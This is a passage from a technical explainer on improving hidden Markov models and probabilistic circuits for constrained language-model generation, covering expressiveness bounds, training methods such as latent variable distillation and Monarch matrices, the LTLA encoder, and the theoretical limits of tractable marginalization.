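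| Prob-Transformer | Output of a two-layer Transformer | Weighted average | 13.27 million |
| Transformer | Output of a two-layer Transformer | Softmax | 13.27 million |

The models were trained on about 20,000 sequences from the Penn Treebank, a small standard collection of English text, and on 200,000 longer sequences from WikiText-103, which is taken from Wikipedia. On both datasets, the softmax version of each model predicted better than the version that averages. The Logit-HMM roughly matched the Transformer on the Penn Treebank. On WikiText-103 it beat the HMM and the Prob-Transformer, but the Transformer was still better.

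The comparison between the two Transformers is cleaner, because the Logit-HMM has twice as many parameters as the HMM. All the models were also tiny, whereas an HMM used for steering has thousands of states to average over, so the output probably matters less there than in these tests.

The Logit-HMM can't simply replace the HMM in a steering system. The HMM's lookahead table needs only one number for each pair of hidden state and automaton state, because the lookahead for a mixture of hidden states is the average of the lookaheads for the separate states. With the Logit-HMM's softmax, the prediction from an even mixture of two states is not the average of the predictions from each state, so the table would give incorrect lookaheads.

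### One tree for every text

The other cause concerns how strongly two parts of a text can depend on each other. Suppose we divide the variables into two groups, A and B. The separation rank of a function f is the smallest number R for which

f(a, b) = g₁(a) · h₁(b) + … + g_R(a) · h_R(b)

for some functions g and h. If A and B are independent, their joint probability is a single product and the rank is 1. If B is an exact copy of A, and A has V equally likely values, the rank is V.

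In an HMM with h states, the separation rank between the past and the future is at most h, because the future depends on the past only through one hidden state. Yidou-Weng and colleagues express the same limit in bits. The past can give at most log₂ h bits of information about the future, which is 12 bits for 4,096 states and 15 for 32,768. Identifying one of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens takes 15.6 bits if all are equally likely, so even Ctrl-G's largest HMM could not reliably carry a single arbitrary token forward.

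Other ways of dividing the text can have a much higher rank. If every second token in a 32-token text repeats the one before it, and A contains the odd positions and B the even ones, the separation rank is V¹⁶ for a vocabulary of V tokens. A circuit whose tree joins each token to its copy can represent this text with only 16 mixtures of V components each, because the ranks multiply when product nodes combine the mixtures.

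Zhao and colleagues state that for every structured-decomposable circuit, some division of the variables that fits its tree has a separation rank whose logarithm is of order T log d, ignoring smaller factors. T is the number of variables, and d measures how much information each part of the circuit can pass on. An earlier result for Transformers gives d log d, where d is here the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The two results are similar when T and d are similar. The proof for circuits establishes only an upper bound, so it doesn't show that every circuit reaches this rank, although the example with repeated tokens does reach it.

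The high rank does not help if the tree does not fit the text. For example, if the second half of the text repeats the first half and the tree first splits the text in the middle, the circuit needs V¹⁶ components at the top to represent the copying exactly.

Zhao and colleagues tested both kinds of copying with two circuits that differed only in their trees. One tree joined neighbouring tokens, and the other joined each token in the first half to the matching one in the second half. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the next token, so lower is better:

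| Text | Tree joining neighbours | Tree joining the two halves | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each token repeated at once | 3.158 | 6.283 | 3.018 |
| First half repeated as second half | 6.297 | 3.144 | 3.018 |

These figures fit a vocabulary of 512 tokens. Guessing uniformly would then give a loss of 6.238, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 3.018, since about half the tokens are random. Each circuit came close to the perfect predictor's loss when it had the right tree, but apparently learned nothing about the copying when it had the wrong one.

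A Transformer can handle both texts because its attention mechanism chooses, for each input, which positions to combine. Real language needs some of this flexibility, since nearby words form phrases and a verb may depend on a subject many words earlier. But the evidence that this flexibility improves prediction on real text is weaker. When Zhao and colleagues forced Transformers to combine positions according to a fixed tree, the loss on the Penn Treebank rose from 3.818 to 3.827 with one tree and 3.871 with another. These increases raise perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by only about 1% and 5%.

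### Mixing several trees

A circuit that is decomposable but not structured-decomposable can use more than one tree. Zhao and colleagues show why this makes it strictly more expressive. Let A and B be functions with small circuits that follow different trees, and suppose no single tree gives both of them small circuits. Add a binary variable s and define

F(y, s) = A(y) if s = 1, and B(y) if s = 0

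A small decomposable circuit for F needs only a sum node that chooses between the two smaller circuits. If F also had a small circuit with a single fixed tree, setting s to 1 would give a circuit for A, and setting s to 0 would give one for B. Both would follow the same tree, which contradicts the assumption. The theorem assumes a suitable pair exists, and Zhao and colleagues cite earlier proofs of exponential differences in size between several classes of circuits.

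The difficulty is in training. Zhao and colleagues mixed circuits with different trees, either training each one separately first or training the whole mixture from scratch:

| Dataset | Best single tree | Mixture, trained separately first | Mixture, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of copying | 6.219 | 5.431 | 6.117 |
| Questions about flights | 6.975 | 6.779 | 6.755 |
| Penn Treebank | 6.527 | 6.527 | 6.531 |

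The mixture helped most with artificial text and made no difference on the Penn Treebank, where it combined nine trees. The circuits in this test were very small, with eight components in each part for the Penn Treebank, so larger circuits might benefit more from the mixture.

Such a mixture would also make steering harder, because multiplying a finite automaton by a circuit that joins distant tokens could produce an exponentially large circuit.

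### Training larger models

A larger HMM can represent everything a smaller one can, so adding states should never make the best possible model worse. *Scaling Hidden Markov Language Models* (2020) tried to make large HMMs practical by restricting which states can emit which words and using a neural network to generate the parameters. But extra size helps little if training doesn't use it well. Dang, Liu and Van den Broeck (2022) found in *Sparse Probabilistic Circuits via Pruning and Growing* that large circuits wasted most of their capacity because training used only a few of the connections in each layer.

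The hidden states are a large part of the problem. Expectation maximization has to infer them from a random starting point, and it can settle on a poor solution. Latent variable distillation, which Liu, Zhang and Van den Broeck (2022) introduced in *Scaling Up Probabilistic Circuits by Latent Variable Distillation*, uses a neural network to suggest the states. For an HMM, it works as follows:

1. BERT, a Transformer that represents text as lists of numbers, processes the end of each training text from a given position onward.
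2. A clustering algorithm sorts these representations into as many groups as the HMM has states. Texts with similar endings fall into the same group.
3. The group number becomes the hidden state at that position, and the program repeats the process for every other position.
4. With all the states filled in, the program sets the HMM's probabilities by counting. It then continues with ordinary expectation maximization, which can change the suggested states.

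Liu, Zhang and Van den Broeck tested HMMs with 128 to 1,250 states on WikiText-2, a collection of about two million tokens from Wikipedia. As they added states, performance soon stopped improving for models trained from random starting points, but kept improving up to 1,250 states for models trained with distillation. *Understanding the Distillation Process from Deep Generative Models to Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (2023) reports that the resulting circuit can outperform the neural model that guided it. This is possible because the circuit also learns from the data and does not have to copy the neural model's mistakes.

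Longer training helps too. Liu and colleagues used their PyJuice library to retrain the kind of HMM that GeLaTo used, which had started from latent variable distillation. Many more rounds of training lowered its perplexity on CommonGen sentences from 9.78 to 8.81. Doubling the number of states from 4,096 to 8,192 then lowered it only to 8.65. For a circuit trained on small images, more training and a wider search for good settings reduced the bits per colour value from 4.82 to 4.33. Some of the apparent weakness of circuits therefore came from too little training. PyJuice made longer training more practical because it runs faster and uses two to five times less memory than earlier software.

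### Half a million hidden states

The transition matrix is the main obstacle to adding more states. An HMM with h states has h² transition probabilities, so doubling the number of states quadruples the work. *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2025) replaces this matrix with two sets of smaller ones.

For an HMM with 262,144 states, the program arranges the current values in a grid of 512 rows and 512 columns. It multiplies each column by its own 512 × 512 matrix, then does the same for each row. A value can still reach any position in the grid, because the first step can move it to any row and the second to any column. The two steps take about 268 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion for the full matrix. For h states, the number of multiplications falls from h² to 2h^1.5.

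The idea comes from multiplying circuits. As in the product of an HMM and an automaton, multiplying two HMMs produces a Kronecker product, which a program can apply in two steps of this kind. A Kronecker product uses one small matrix for all the columns and one for all the rows, while a Monarch matrix allows a different one for each column and each row. Zhang and colleagues can therefore train smaller HMMs first and multiply them to initialize the large one, which worked better than starting from random values.

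They tested the method on text8, where the model predicts one of 27 characters at a time, and on LM1B, a large collection of sentences with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. On text8, the number of states rose from 32,768 to 524,288. D3PM and SEDD are diffusion models, and their figures are upper limits on the true values:

| Model | text8, bits per character | LM1B, perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| HMM | 1.69 | 320.8 |
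| HMM with Monarch matrices | 1.57 | 190.3 |
| D3PM | at most 1.61 | at most 137.9 |
| SEDD | at most 1.47 | at most 40.2 |

On text8, which is modeled character by character, the larger HMM comes close to the diffusion models. On whole tokens, its perplexity is still more than four times SEDD's, and the comparison does not include a large autoregressive Transformer. Limited use of context and imperfect training are likely causes of the remaining gap on text8. The gap can't come from having too few distributions to average, since half a million states are plenty for 27 characters.

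Monarch matrices may also help less with steering. Yidou-Weng and colleagues used them in HMMs that imitate GPT2-large and found no significant improvement for the same amount of computation. An HMM with 16,384 states and Monarch matrices was not much better than an ordinary HMM with 1,024 states. The two studies used different data and vocabularies, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

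### States that learn too little

Extra states are useful only if they carry more information. In *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits*, Shao and Liu (2026) measured how much information the states carry in circuits trained on small pieces of photographs. Each observed value has a hidden variable, and a tree connects the hidden variables. Cutting the tree at one of them divides the image into two parts. They calculated the mutual information between the parts, the number of bits one part reveals about the other.

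A hidden variable with 2,048 states can carry up to 11 bits of information between the two parts of an image. The trained circuits carried 3.62 bits on average, whereas the two parts of a real image share at least 8.37 bits, by a neural network's estimate. Doubling the number of states raises the limit by one bit, but from 16 to 2,048 states, each doubling raised the amount the trained circuits carried by only 0.23 bits on average. The circuits had enough capacity for most of the dependence in the data, so the shortfall came largely from training.

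Shao and Liu prove that training fails if all hidden states start with the same probabilities. Every update then changes the states in the same way, so they stay identical and the two parts remain independent, however many states there are. Random starting values break the symmetry, but some starting values do this much better than others.

With good starting values, a circuit assigns different images to different states. Shao and Liu therefore check early in training that each image is assigned mainly to a few states and that many states are used across all the images. The second check is needed because a circuit that puts every image in the same state would pass the first. They compared 13 sets of starting values for an HMM, and the set they chose this way after two rounds of training ended up almost as good as the best.

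For image circuits with 1,024 states, choosing both the tree and the starting values this way raised the log-likelihood by 11.62 per image, nearly as much as the 12.70 gained by doubling the number of states from 512 to 1,024. The improvement is still less than half a percent of the total. Ordinary random starting values also beat latent variable distillation at five of seven sizes, which suggests that neural guidance matters less with newer training methods.

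### Encoding the past with the language model

An HMM in a steering system has to summarise the prefix and calculate what may follow. Only the second task involves a sum over exponentially many texts. Learning to Look Ahead (LTLA), a method by Yidou-Weng and colleagues, therefore leaves the first task to the language model, which has already processed the prefix to predict the next token.

A small network takes the language model's internal representation of the prefix and outputs a probability for each hidden state. The HMM then gives the probability of every continuation:

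q(continuation | prefix) = Σᵢ q_network(state i | prefix) · q_HMM(continuation | state i)

In the simplest version, the small network is a single linear layer and the language model does not change. The program trains this layer and the HMM together to make the language model's own continuations as probable as possible.

The HMM's transition and emission probabilities are the same for every prefix, so a program still computes the lookahead table only once per rule. If a network produced a new HMM for each prefix, the program would have to compute a new table at every step. LTLA also runs the network on the current prefix and then uses one ordinary HMM step to estimate how each candidate token would change the state probabilities, so it doesn't have to run the language model once for every candidate.

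Given those state probabilities, the sum over all continuations is exact. Every output still obeys the rule, as long as the network gives each hidden state some probability. However, the predictions at successive steps may not come from a single distribution over whole texts. LTLA can calculate probabilities for what follows a known prefix, but unlike an ordinary HMM, it cannot calculate them for a missing token earlier in the text.

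In tests with GPT2-large, LTLA lowered the perplexity of continuations by 10% to 15% compared with ordinary HMMs of the same size. For the next token alone, the reduction was 60%. The advantage is smaller for later tokens, because their predictions depend more on the HMM's transitions. LTLA gives "season" and "game" much higher probabilities when the prefix contains "coach" than when it contains "employee".

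On CommonGen, LTLA raised BLEU-4 from 29.0 to 32.1, and all its sentences still contained every keyword. Ctrl-G's much larger HMM had reached 31.5 without a neural encoder, so a larger HMM can provide about the same gain. LTLA had a smaller effect on toxicity, because steering with an ordinary HMM had already removed most of it.

The neural encoder can also use information that an HMM cannot represent. Yidou-Weng and colleagues used LTLA to steer the image-captioning model Qwen2-VL away from toxic captions for hateful memes. LTLA lowered maximum toxicity from 0.249 to 0.188, compared with 0.224 for an instruction in the prompt. It also raised perplexity from 2.36 to 3.56, so the captions may have become less natural.

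A better encoder can choose the state probabilities more accurately, but it cannot remove the limit of log₂ h bits, because everything it extracts from the prefix still has to pass through one of h hidden states. Replacing the linear layer with a larger network, or retraining the language model along with it, lowered perplexity further but required more computation.

### Must a tractable model be a circuit?

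If circuits are hard to improve, another kind of model might offer the same exact probabilities. *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization* (Broadrick, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) asks whether every function over binary variables whose marginals are easy to compute also has a small circuit. Its broad definition of a circuit allows negative numbers and does not require every product node to be decomposable, but the circuit must compute a polynomial in which no variable is raised to a power above one. All the well-known models with tractable marginals fit this definition.

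The answer is no, unless every #P problem has an efficient algorithm. The counterexample uses parity equations, such as "an odd number of x₁, x₂ and x₃ equal 1". The function outputs 1 if all the equations hold and 0 otherwise. Its marginals are easy to compute by Gaussian elimination, the usual method for solving linear equations. If the equations don't contradict one another, each one that doesn't follow from the others halves the number of solutions, so 10 such equations in 30 variables leave 2²⁰ solutions.

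To show that the function has no small circuit, Broadrick and colleagues use another question that every small circuit can answer. The two-variable circuit from earlier gives the four states probabilities of 0.192, 0.468, 0.208 and 0.132. If a program multiplies the probability of each state by t once for every variable that equals 1, and then adds up the results, it gets

0.132 + 0.676t + 0.192t²

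The coefficient of t, 0.676, is the probability that exactly one variable equals 1. Any small circuit can compute such a polynomial efficiently. But for a suitable system of parity equations, counting the solutions with a given number of ones is #P-hard. A small circuit for the function would therefore let us solve this problem efficiently.

The counterexample would make a poor proxy for steering, because steering with automata requires more than tractable marginals. A finite automaton with k + 2 states can check the rule "exactly k variables equal 1". A model that samples uniformly from the solutions of the parity equations would have tractable marginals, but conditioning it on this rule would be #P-hard.

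Broadrick and colleagues also consider a stronger requirement, that the sum must be easy to compute whatever weight is given to each value of each variable. TRACE uses this kind of weighted sum when it multiplies token weights into an HMM. They prove that any function meeting this requirement does have a small circuit. The proof assumes an idealised computer that stores and calculates with real numbers exactly, and it is an open question whether the result holds for ordinary computers.

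Even if it does, HMMs are only a small part of this broad class. Determinantal point processes, which model sets of varied items, have small circuits in the broad class, but nobody knows whether they still do when every product node must be decomposable, as in the circuits researchers now use for steering.
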